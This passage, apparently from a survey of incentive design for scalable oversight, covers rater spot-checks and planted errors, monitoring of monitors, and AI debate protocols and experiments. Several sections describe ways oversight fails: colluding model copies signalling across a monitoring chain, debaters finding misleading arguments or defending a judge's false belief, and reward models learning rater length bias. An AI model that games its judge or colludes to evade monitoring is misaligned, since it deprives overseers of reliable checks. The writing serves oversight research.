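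Promising the model an outcome it had ranked highly made almost no difference. The judges preferred the resulting work 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well had a much larger effect, and the judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, and its work won 61.2% of comparisons. When the prompt promised a harmful outcome, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no promised outcome. The models could therefore vary the quality of their work, but promising outcomes they said they preferred did not measurably improve it.

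*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on a wide range of tasks. Telling a model that its effort was pointless reliably led to shorter and worse responses. Promises of money, threats of punishment and appeals to a higher purpose had mixed effects. The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated with other models' ratings of the effort in their work (between 0.31 and 0.44). The correlation could partly reflect differences between tasks, since models reported low motivation for tasks such as counting to a billion, which they were also unlikely to complete.

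These experiments suggest that describing a scoring rule in a prompt is an unreliable substitute for training with it. The description might still help as an instruction, for instance by making it clear that errors are penalized. Neither study had models report probabilities under a stated scoring rule, so the results don't show whether describing the rule would make those reports more honest.

### Choosing which experiments to run

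In research, the most important decision is often which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on a single advanced chip. The model's reasoning did not count towards this limit, so the setup encouraged careful thought before each use of the chip.

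Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could match a result that took an expert 40 hours in about 17. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because efficiency varied widely between problems. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

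The models did not make full use of reasoning, even though extra reasoning did not reduce their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn set up a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. This version often wrote numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, although the difference could be due to chance.

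The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Repeating one uses computing time without directly producing a better result, so the scoring rewarded it only indirectly. But the experts worked under the same scoring, so the incentive alone does not explain the difference.

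All of this took place with quick, reliable feedback on every attempt. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests the ability to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a judgement that gets no such feedback. It compares each choice with the preferences of experienced researchers. Human researchers match those preferences only an estimated 77% of the time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also removed the feedback from four of their own problems, so the models no longer saw their scores or knew exactly how the scoring worked. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, these drops were not statistically significant, and the experts had worked with feedback. Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public data that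 it expected to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

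## Keeping human raters and reward models attentive

When there is no answer key, developers usually pay people to compare a model's answers and then train a reward model on their choices. If the raters only skim, this affects the reward model and then the model trained with it.

The reward model gives each of two answers a number, s_A and s_B. The gap between them implies a probability that a rater will prefer answer A:

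P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The training algorithm minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. This is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed. The rule is strictly proper, so the reward model does best when its probabilities match how often raters choose each answer. But the model learns to predict the rater's label, which may not reflect which answer is better.

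Suppose careful raters choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 80% of the time. If all raters are careful, the reward model learns to score the correct answer ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, higher than the incorrect one. If half of them choose at random, raters pick the correct answer only 65% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.62. The reward model still scores the correct answer higher, and the developer can partly compensate for the smaller gap by collecting more labels.

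If the careless half of the raters always choose the longer answer instead, raters overall prefer a short correct answer to a long incorrect one only 40% of the time. The reward model then scores the incorrect answer 0.41 higher, and the model trained on those scores learns to write long answers. Collecting more labels does not correct this bias, because the reward model only estimates the same preference more precisely.

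### How many labels to check

Suppose the designer spot-checks a random share a of the labels and pays a flat sum for the rest. If a careful read has an information gain of g on a scored item and costs the rater c, reading pays when

a × g ≥ c.

The gain is subject to the limit from "The strongest incentive for a single check", which is min(m, 1 − m) × (h − f) for a flaw rate m, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f. The table applies it to the check from the rare-flaw example, where h − f is 0.667:

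| Share of answers with a flaw | Largest gain | Share to score if c = 0.05 | Share to score if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.067 | 75% | 15% |
| 5% | 0.033 | Impossible | 30% |
| 1% | 0.007 | Impossible | Impossible |

These shares leave no margin. The effort of reading an item varies with the length of the answer and the time of day, and the designer can't observe it. If that effort, measured in the same units as the incentive, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.08, a rater facing an incentive of 0.05 reads only half the items.

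The designer can also reduce the effort of checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, and describes a study of overreliance (accepting incorrect AI output). Participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. In the 10% row, halving the checking effort c from 0.05 to 0.025 would halve the share of labels to score, from 75% to about 38%.

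Much of the effort of reviewing AI-written code may go into work other than reading it. Reviewers surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) chose different methods for checking AI-written changes than for human-written ones and ordered them differently, but did not use more of them. A reviewer can often rely on shared context and conversation when checking a familiar colleague's change, but has to work out from scratch why an AI system's change should be safe. The paper recommends judging coding agents partly by how much of this work they leave to the reviewer.

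### Planting known errors

A designer whose AI system is usually right can raise the gain from checking by adding answers with planted flaws. If 10 of 100 answers are flawed, adding 80 flawed ones brings the flaw rate to 50%. The best possible gain from the same check rises from 0.067 to 0.333, and the best scoring rule becomes simply 1 point for a correct verdict. But raters then have to read 180 answers to review the original 100.

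Balancing only the items that count towards the score takes less work. The designer mixes in known items, half with a planted flaw and half verified as sound, and pays a flat sum for everything else. Verdicts affect the rater's pay only on known items, so the rater does best to treat every item as if it were a known one. The gain on a scored item is therefore 0.333, even though most of the real answers are sound. With c = 0.05, known items need to make up 15% of the work, or about 18 for every 100 real answers. Random audits would require trusted verdicts on 75 of every 100 real answers.

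The verified sound items are essential because a rater scored only on planted flaws could answer "flawed" every time and earn the full score without reading.

If the designer asks raters for probabilities instead of verdicts, the designer needs to adjust the reports. The scored items are evenly split between sound and flawed, and a flag is six times as likely on a flawed item, so a rater who thinks only of the scored items should report an 86% chance of a flaw after a flag. Among the real answers, sound ones outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so the odds of a flaw fall from 6 to 6/9 and the probability falls to 40%. A designer who used the 86% without adjustment would discard many good answers.

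Raters scored on planted errors can also learn to look for the wrong thing. Suppose a quick scan takes 0.01 in effort and catches planted errors almost as well as a careful read, with h − f at 0.6 instead of 0.667, but misses most real flaws. With 15% known items, scanning yields 0.035 after subtracting effort, and careful reading yields zero. Even if every item counted, the careful read would add only 0.033 to the score for 0.04 more effort. A higher audit rate therefore can't solve this problem, and the designer needs planted errors that are as hard to find as real ones.

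Known items need upkeep too, because raters may recognise items that the designer reuses, or share lists of them. The designer should also keep most planted errors out of the reward model's training data. Otherwise, the model could learn what artificial mistakes look like.

### Who monitors the monitor

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) develops a general theory of such tests for a monitor whose observations are private and costly. The working paper (Rahman, 2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she paid a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob would report one without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch would have the same problem. A flat wage would give him no reason to lie, but it wouldn't give him a reason to count.

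Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he does not. Bob has to count the money to find out which report will earn his wage.

In Rahman's formal model, an owner tests a monitor by sometimes secretly asking a worker to shirk. Checking on the worker costs the monitor 1. If the owner runs this test one day in ten, a correct report of shirking pays 10 and a correct report of work pays 1.11. A monitor who checks collects 2 on average, while one who always gives the same report collects 1, so the difference just covers the cost of checking. These are the two payments of the V-shaped rule for a 10% flaw rate, multiplied by ten. If the owner tests the monitor one day in a hundred, the larger payment has to be 100. Rahman acknowledges that real payments may be limited, which would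 also limit how rare the tests can be.

The owner also loses the work that the worker does not do during the tests. Rahman suggests that a harmless deviation could avoid this loss, such as asking the worker to change the colour of their socks. In a review of AI-written code, the equivalent might be an odd variable name. Finding it would show that the reviewer had opened the file, but not that they had followed the logic.

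Some shortcuts are harmless. Rahman considers a monitor who replaces the intended checks with a substitute that no test could distinguish from them, whatever the workers do. The substitute must still catch the workers' misconduct, because otherwise a test could expose it. The quick scan is harmful because planted errors cover only some of the flaws in real answers.

Collusion is a more serious weakness. If the worker tells the monitor about the secret request, both can avoid effort and still collect their pay. Rahman answers that keeping the secret is also an equilibrium, but that does not guarantee they will keep it. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies guardians who monitor one another in a chain and have no ethical motives. Monitoring is impossible if rewards and punishments are bounded and neighbours in the chain can strike corrupt deals. A developer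 who has one model plant errors and another find them should therefore ensure that the first cannot signal to the second. This may be especially difficult if both are copies of the same model.

### Paying for a first draft that others revise

Review can also weaken the incentives of whoever produced the work. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) models an analyst who makes a first report on a yes-or-no question and a series of reviewers who then confirm or overturn it. The analyst's hidden effort makes the first report more likely to be right. In the basic version, each reviewer wants to get the answer right and sees only the previous verdict and one new piece of evidence.

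The designer can reward the analyst if the final verdict is correct, or if it agrees with the first report. Let S be the probability that a correct first report survives review, and R the probability that review repairs an incorrect one. If effort raises the accuracy of the first report by Δ, it raises the chance of each reward by

correct final verdict: Δ(S − R)
agreement with the first report: Δ(S + R − 1).

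Provided both are positive, agreement gives the stronger incentive exactly when R is more than one half. Good reviewers correct the analyst's mistakes, so the final verdict is nearly as accurate after a careless report as after a careful one. Those same corrections make agreement informative, because an incorrect report seldom survives. In Ye's numerical example, effort raises the accuracy of the first report from 55% to 65%:

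| Number of reviewers | Chance of repairing a mistake | Effect of effort on a correct final verdict | Effect of effort on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| 40 | 75% | 0.001 | 0.051 |

If effort costs 0.005 and the bonus cannot exceed 0.20, effort must raise the chance of earning the bonus by at least 0.025. Paying for a correct final verdict then works with up to three reviewers, and paying for agreement works with two or more. If reviewers copy the first report, agreement is certain, so paying for it gives no incentive, whereas the final verdict still reflects the analyst's full effort.

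Checking the first report directly against the truth is better than either because it preserves the full effect of 0.10. Ye's condition for random audits has the same form as a × g ≥ c. With these numbers, the designer would need to audit a quarter of first reports.

The result suggests that a developer who trains a drafting model on the quality of the finished product may give it little reason to work carefully if strong reviewers revise every draft. Developers could estimate S and R from a sample of cases with known answers, as Ye recommends for organisations. But the model leaves out several things that matter for AI:

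- The analyst's finding automatically becomes the report, so the analyst cannot lie.
- Reviewers' effort is taken as given, although they may skim too.
- Effort affects the review only by making the first report more accurate. A drafting model might instead earn the agreement reward by writing persuasively enough to keep reviewers from overturning a mistake.
- The two answers are equally likely in the main model. When one is much more common, an unpopular report that survives review may be stronger evidence of effort than a popular one.

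(Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another raises the problems described in "Scoring reports when no one knows the answer".)

### When the reviewer is a model

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how an AI reviewer's effort depends on the error rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, and a server counted how many lines Sonnet looked up. Nine lookups covered the whole draft. In 120 reviews, the experimenters told the reviewer the true error rate.

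They had expected effort to rise gradually with the error rate. Instead, 96% of the reviews made either no lookups or all nine, and the switch came at an error rate between 2% and 5%. The condition a × g ≥ c predicts this jump when every line is equally costly to check and equally likely to be wrong, because if one lookup is worthwhile, they all are. They note that the reviewer does the arithmetic in its prompt, so a reviewer with less explicit instructions might behave differently.

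The reviewer made mistakes because it didn't look up the relevant lines. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Review worked, but it was a poor use of computation in this task, because drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet 5.5 do the task alone with high reasoning effort.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested ways of checking the work of AI agents. Asking an agent to recheck its own work brought limited gains for the extra cost. Adding a separate low-cost critic did better, consistently improving results on two benchmarks at a total cost of 1.00 to 1.25 times the baseline. Using four critics instead of one raised average accuracy by another 3.1 percentage points and multiplied the total cost by 1.33. Showing critics the agent's full record, instead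 of just the requirements and the changes, raised the critics' cost by 29% to 43% without consistently improving the outcome.

An ordinary reward model does roughly the same amount of computation for answers of the same length, however hard they are to judge. A reasoning reward model writes out an analysis before giving its score, so it can do more computation for difficult comparisons. A developer might train it by giving it a reward of 1 whenever it picks the answer that raters preferred. If the two answers appear in random order, the prior is 50%, and this reward is already the V-shaped rule.

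The incentive may weaken after a first glance, though, as it did for the second look in the rare-flaw example. Suppose the length of the answers moves the reward model's belief to 70%, and a careful analysis would then move it to either 85% or 55%. The reward model picks the same answer in every case, so the simple reward pays nothing for the analysis. If the reward model reports a probability and receives a quadratic score, the analysis is worth 0.0225. Under either reward, the analysis is still aimed at predicting what raters chose, including any careless choices. (Judges in debates are covered in "Debate as an incentive to search for evidence".)

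### When experts disagree about the answer

Audits and planted errors both require trusted answers, which are hard to get for the most difficult judgements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to collect such answers for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner.

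Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

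These figures also affect incentives. If a careful rater matches the trusted label as often as these researchers matched one another, the gain from careful work under the V-shaped rule is the agreement rate minus 0.5. At 53% agreement, the gain is 0.03, which is too small to justify effort equivalent to 0.10 even if every judgement is audited. At 77%, the gain is 0.27, and auditing 37% of the judgements is enough. But the filtered labels cover only clear cases, so a rater who realised this could skim any comparison that looked close.

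More effort would resolve only some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues traced 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. More careful reading can't resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

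AI judges do worse than the researchers on these pairs. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved with more reasoning in both settings, and the other leading models all scored close enough to 50% that chance could explain their results. With only 92 pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

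The instructions told judges not to focus on how well each proposal answered its prompt. When both proposals came from the same prompt, 42% of the models' explanations still relied on this. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four minutes discussing it, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Another commenter pointed out that only the researchers could discuss their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who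 have talked to each other.

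## Debate as an incentive to search for evidence

Raters and reward models can judge only the evidence that reaches them. Debate has two AI systems find evidence for opposite sides and rewards each for persuading the judge. Lawyers in an adversarial trial have similar incentives. A lawyer doesn't have to be impartial, and a defence lawyer may keep quiet about facts that would hurt the client. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give an economic reason for such arrangements: two partisans can be easier to motivate than one neutral adviser.

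### Why a neutral adviser costs more

*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) presents an early version of the model. A government can shift its energy policy towards nuclear power or coal, or leave it unchanged. An investigator can search for evidence in favour of nuclear power and for evidence in favour of coal. Each search costs K and succeeds with probability x. If the investigator finds evidence for only one option, the government chooses that option. If the investigator finds evidence for both or neither, the government keeps its current policy.

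The government can base the investigator's pay on the decision but not on the evidence. Tirole argues that evidence is often hard to describe in a contract beforehand, which is why a client pays a lawyer according to the verdict and the damages. A neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides therefore gets the same pay as one who finds nothing, because the decision is the same in both cases.

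Suppose x is 0.3, and the adviser earns w if the policy changes in either direction and nothing if it stays the same. With one search, the policy changes with probability 0.30. With two, it changes only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The second search adds only 0.12 to the adviser's chance of earning w, because it sometimes cancels what the first one found. It is worthwhile only if 0.12w is at least K, so w must be at least 8.33K. The adviser then earns 0.42 × 8.33K = 3.5K on average, for work that costs 2K. More generally, the average pay is

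2K(1 − x)/(1 − 2x).

This is 2.25K when x is 0.1 and 6K when x is 0.4. Once x reaches one half, no payment is large enough.

The government can instead hire one advocate for nuclear power and one for coal, and pay each only if their own option wins. If both search, each wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A prize of 4.76K then just covers the cost of a search on average, and the advocates' total average pay is 2K. Searching is worthwhile whatever the other advocate does, because winning is easier against an idle opponent. This rules out an equilibrium in which both stay idle, which can occur with two checkers under peer prediction.

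The incentives are even worse if the adviser sees the result of the first search before deciding whether to do the second. An adviser who has found evidence for nuclear power will stop, because evidence for coal could only cancel it. The government could make the adviser continue by paying more for an unchanged policy than for a change, but then an adviser who had found nothing would stop instead.

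If the government could pay for evidence directly, one adviser would be enough, because a payment of K/x for each piece of evidence would get both searches done for 2K on average. The case for advocates therefore depends on the government being unable to reward evidence directly.

*Conflicting tasks and moral hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment where success at one task could undo success at the other. Participants chose to work on both tasks significantly less often when one person was responsible for both than when two people had one each.

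### Advocates who hide what they find

So far, we have assumed that investigators disclose everything they find. But an advocate for nuclear power may come across evidence for coal while searching, and has no reason to reveal it. Tirole acknowledges that hiding evidence can make decisions too cautious. If the nuclear advocate hides the evidence for coal and the coal advocate finds none, the government keeps a policy it should have changed.

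One reply is that a neutral adviser also has a reason to hide evidence if pay depends on the decision. An adviser who has found evidence on both sides can suppress one piece and collect the payment for a change. Letting the adviser do this even makes the work cheaper, because a second success no longer cancels the first:

| Arrangement when x = 0.3 | Payment for a change of policy | Chance of a change | Average total pay |
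|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser who discloses everything | 8.33K | 0.42 | 3.50K |
| One adviser who may hide evidence | 4.76K | 0.51 | 2.43K |
| Two advocates | 4.76K, to the winner | 0.42 | 2.00K |

When an adviser may hide evidence, the government wrongly changes its policy in the 9% of cases where both searches succeed. Two advocates each have a reason to find and present evidence the other would rather leave out.

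Another reply is that advocates may learn so much more that the decision improves despite the distortion. *Essays on communication games with multiple informants* compares a judge who investigates alone with one who hears evidence from advocates. When evidence is verifiable and takes effort to collect, the judge expects to make fewer errors with advocates, because the advocate with the burden of proof works harder than an impartial judge would. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither method is always better. In their model, the adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while the neutral investigator averages all the evidence.

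Timing also affects the advocates' incentives. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) give each advocate two chances to search. If the nuclear advocate finds evidence at the first attempt, the coal advocate can at best restore the tie, and will therefore stop searching unless a tie pays something. In the cheapest contract that keeps both advocates searching, a tie pays half as much as a win, and a loss pays nothing.

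This contract leaves the advocates with large profits. Suppose evidence for each option exists half the time, and one search finds existing evidence 60% of the time. A first search then succeeds with probability 0.30, and a second search after a failure with probability 0.17. The prize has to be about 11.7K, although the two advocates' searches cost only 3.4K on average. Beniers and colleagues show that the government can reduce these profits by having the advocates search in turn, because the second advocate's pay can then depend on what the first one found. But taking turns slows the decision or reduces the amount of searching.

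These profits do not matter for a model in training, and the contract has the same form as the usual zero-sum reward in AI debate, with the reward split equally in a tie. A debater then has a reason to keep searching even after its opponent has found something.

### What an AI debater gains from searching

In all these models, searches find only genuine evidence. AI debaters can also look for misleading arguments, and a reward for winning encourages them to find whatever persuades the judge.

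Suppose a debater's reward is the judge's final probability for its side, starting from 0.5. An argument that survives the opponent's reply moves this probability by 0.3. Genuine evidence is harder to find than a misleading argument but survives more often:

| What the debater looks for | Chance of finding it | Chance that it survives the reply | Average gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine evidence | 30% | 90% | 0.081 |
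| A misleading argument, if the judge follows most rebuttals | 60% | 40% | 0.072 |
| A misleading argument, if the judge misses many rebuttals | 60% | 60% | 0.108 |

When the judge follows most rebuttals, a search that deducts 0.075 from a debater's payoff is worthwhile only if the debater looks for genuine evidence. When the judge misses many rebuttals, searching for misleading arguments yields a higher payoff than searching for genuine evidence, even for a debater defending the correct answer.

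Debaters therefore put effort into finding the truth only if genuine evidence has the larger product of the two chances. The opponent has to be able to find the flaw in a misleading argument with reasonable effort, and the judge has to understand the explanation of the flaw. The judge also has to read both the argument and the explanation (see "Keeping human raters and reward models attentive"). If the judge ignores the arguments half the time, every gain in the table is halved.

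The debaters also need similar stakes. Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019), in *Searching for evidence*, model a company that wants approval for a merger and a regulator that wants to block it. The company gains far more from winning, so it investigates every issue in the case, while the regulator may not search at all because it has little chance of catching up. Restricting the case to fewer issues limits the company's advantage and can make searching worthwhile for the regulator. The judge then loses some information but hears from both sides, and may make better decisions overall. Two AI debaters can have equal rewards, but one may still find arguments more easily. Limiting the number of disputed points might help then too.

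Developers often test an oversight method by counting how often the judge reaches the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that this can be misleading. Because current models are already quite truthful, a weak judge who simply believed a strong model would score better than one who used any protocol, while providing no oversight. The paper proposes measuring the agent score difference, which is the score a model gets for arguing for the true answer minus its score for arguing for the false one.

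Suppose a trusting judge gives 90% to whichever answer the model defends. If the model always tells the truth, the judge does very well, but the score difference is 0 because a lie would have earned just as much. A more sceptical judge might give the true answer 70% when the model defends it, and the false answer 40% when the model defends that instead. The score difference is then 0.3, so the model has a reason to be truthful.

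This measure shows which side a model should take, but not how much work it should do. A developer could measure the incentive for effort in a similar way, by comparing a debater's average score with and without a search for genuine evidence, and then doing the same for misleading arguments. (AI safety via market making, a related proposal, is discussed in "Markets that pay for new information".)

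### When a flaw is too costly to find

Irving and colleagues' original theory of AI debate (2018) assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes described a problem that arises when they don't, now known as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may be able to quickly produce an argument that its opponent cannot refute in any reasonable time, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is false.

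Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong, but nothing indicates which. An honest opponent who picks a step at random has a 0.1% chance of exposing the flaw. Finding it by checking the steps one by one takes about 500 checks on average, so the search is worthwhile only if the effort of each check is worth less than about 0.2% of the reward for winning. Otherwise, the opponent does best to give up.

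Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, which keeps the honest side's work feasible. Both debaters have limited computing power, and the judge needs even less. In the simplest version, one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), this works only for a limited class of problems.

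Prover-estimator debate, which followed in 2025, covers a broader class. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, and does not have to find the flaw itself.

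A simple payoff with this property treats the challenge as a bet. If the estimator says 90% and the prover objects that this is too high, the prover wins 0.9 if the claim is false and loses 0.1 if it is true. On average, the prover gains nothing if the true chance is 90%, but if it is 70%, the prover gains 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.2, the size of the estimator's error. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so it does best to give honest and accurate probabilities.

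In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. A prover who does not know where the flaw is cannot profit from challenging any of these estimates. But the estimates are not enough to determine whether the whole argument holds, since a tiny change in any of them could change the answer. The method therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on small errors in individual steps.

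Li, Xun and colleagues identify two weaknesses in prover-estimator debate. It guarantees correct results only on average across questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's strategy in a complicated way. Their own protocol, published in October 2026, applies to the same class of problems without these weaknesses:

1. Alice, who defends a claim, divides it into smaller claims and says which of them are true.
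2. Bob, her opponent, can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims. If he succeeds, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues on that claim in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last claim.

For example, suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers and claims that each one meets both conditions. If the assumption is unjustified, at most half of the papers do, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers are doubtful, he can pick one from her list at random and have at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a false claim.

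If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can therefore object that the argument is too sensitive. A linear program gives both the general measure of sensitivity, ρ, and how often Bob should pick each smaller claim. In the first case ρ is 4, and in the second it is 50. Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, or 1/ρᵈ over d rounds.

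With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate exposes a false claim at least one time in 64. Like infrequent spot checks, this gives Alice only a weak reason to verify a claim before defending it. If Bob can repeat the debate about 190 times and needs to win only once, his chance of catching her rises to 95%. The human then makes about 190 judgements, compared with the nearly one million needed to check everything if Alice divided each claim into 99 parts.

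Each debater does best by being honest on every question, whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it is limited to querying humans for verdicts, with no information about how they reach them. The number of queries such a protocol needs for each question grows in proportion to ρᵈ.

These theorems show how much work the debaters need to do, but their rewards include no deduction for that work. Alice has to find out which of the 99 papers are sound, while Bob only has to choose one of them. A developer who deducted points for computation would need to make the reward larger than the deduction for Alice's investigation.

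### Learning what the judge will accept

Most of the theory also assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond to every argument. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption because a model in training has to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. They point out that the model may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists.

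Their model runs over many rounds. In each round, one debater (the proposer) suggests an answer to a new question, and the two debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments. The judge then decides which answer the arguments support. The debaters know a list of possible judges but not which one they face. They see the verdict but never learn the true answer. The theory's measure of error is the number of wrong answers the proposer suggests.

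Lechner and colleagues find cases where debaters who try to defeat each other cannot learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating opponent raises objections to help the judge reach the correct conclusion. A debater who only wants to win has no reason to make an argument that would teach both debaters about the judge but help the other side. Competition can therefore encourage debaters to search for evidence about the question while discouraging them from trying experiments that would reveal what counts as good evidence.

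A judge with a low error rate can also produce a model with a much higher one. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, a few false labels eventually add little more than one mistake each. For debate, Lechner and colleagues construct problems where the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts raise that number to at least the order of d × k. If d is 10 and the judge gets 20 rounds wrong, the debaters may make on the order of 200 mistakes.

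This is a worst case, and not every problem has this property. But it strengthens the argument for careful judges, because a mistaken verdict affects more than the round in which it occurs.

### What the experiments measured

In early experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. When the debaters lacked that advantage, judges in a 2024 study did not consistently do better with debate than they would have by answering alone.

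*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each in three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human participants were not experts, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions.

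| Human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant, and the small drop after consultancy was not. However, the single judges who watched a debate started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and judging from the percentages, there were probably only 92 of them. Their final accuracy of 57.6% could still be due to chance. Talking to other participants after the debate did not improve accuracy further, as it went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were 74.0% accurate, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

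If each debater's reward depends only on winning, the judge's accuracy equals the true side's win rate. The true side won 15 percentage points more often than the false side with single human judges, and about 31 points more often with weighted voting. A jury may therefore give debaters a stronger reason to argue for the true side than a single judge does.

The results for AI judges varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance. For a developer who uses debate as a reward, the judge's final accuracy matters more than the change. With Sonnet 4 as the judge, a debater arguing for the true statement would still win 79% of the time.

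This no longer held when the researchers instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief. The true side then won only 8% of debates, whereas the judge had answered 13% of the questions correctly before the debate. A debater rewarded by this judge would learn to defend the judge's mistake, and putting more effort into studying the judge would make the problem worse.

Adding more AI judges did not reliably solve this. Among three copies of Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the correct view gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong view corrected it only 18% of the time. Copies of one model make poor fellow judges for much the same reason that they make poor peers in peer prediction. The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

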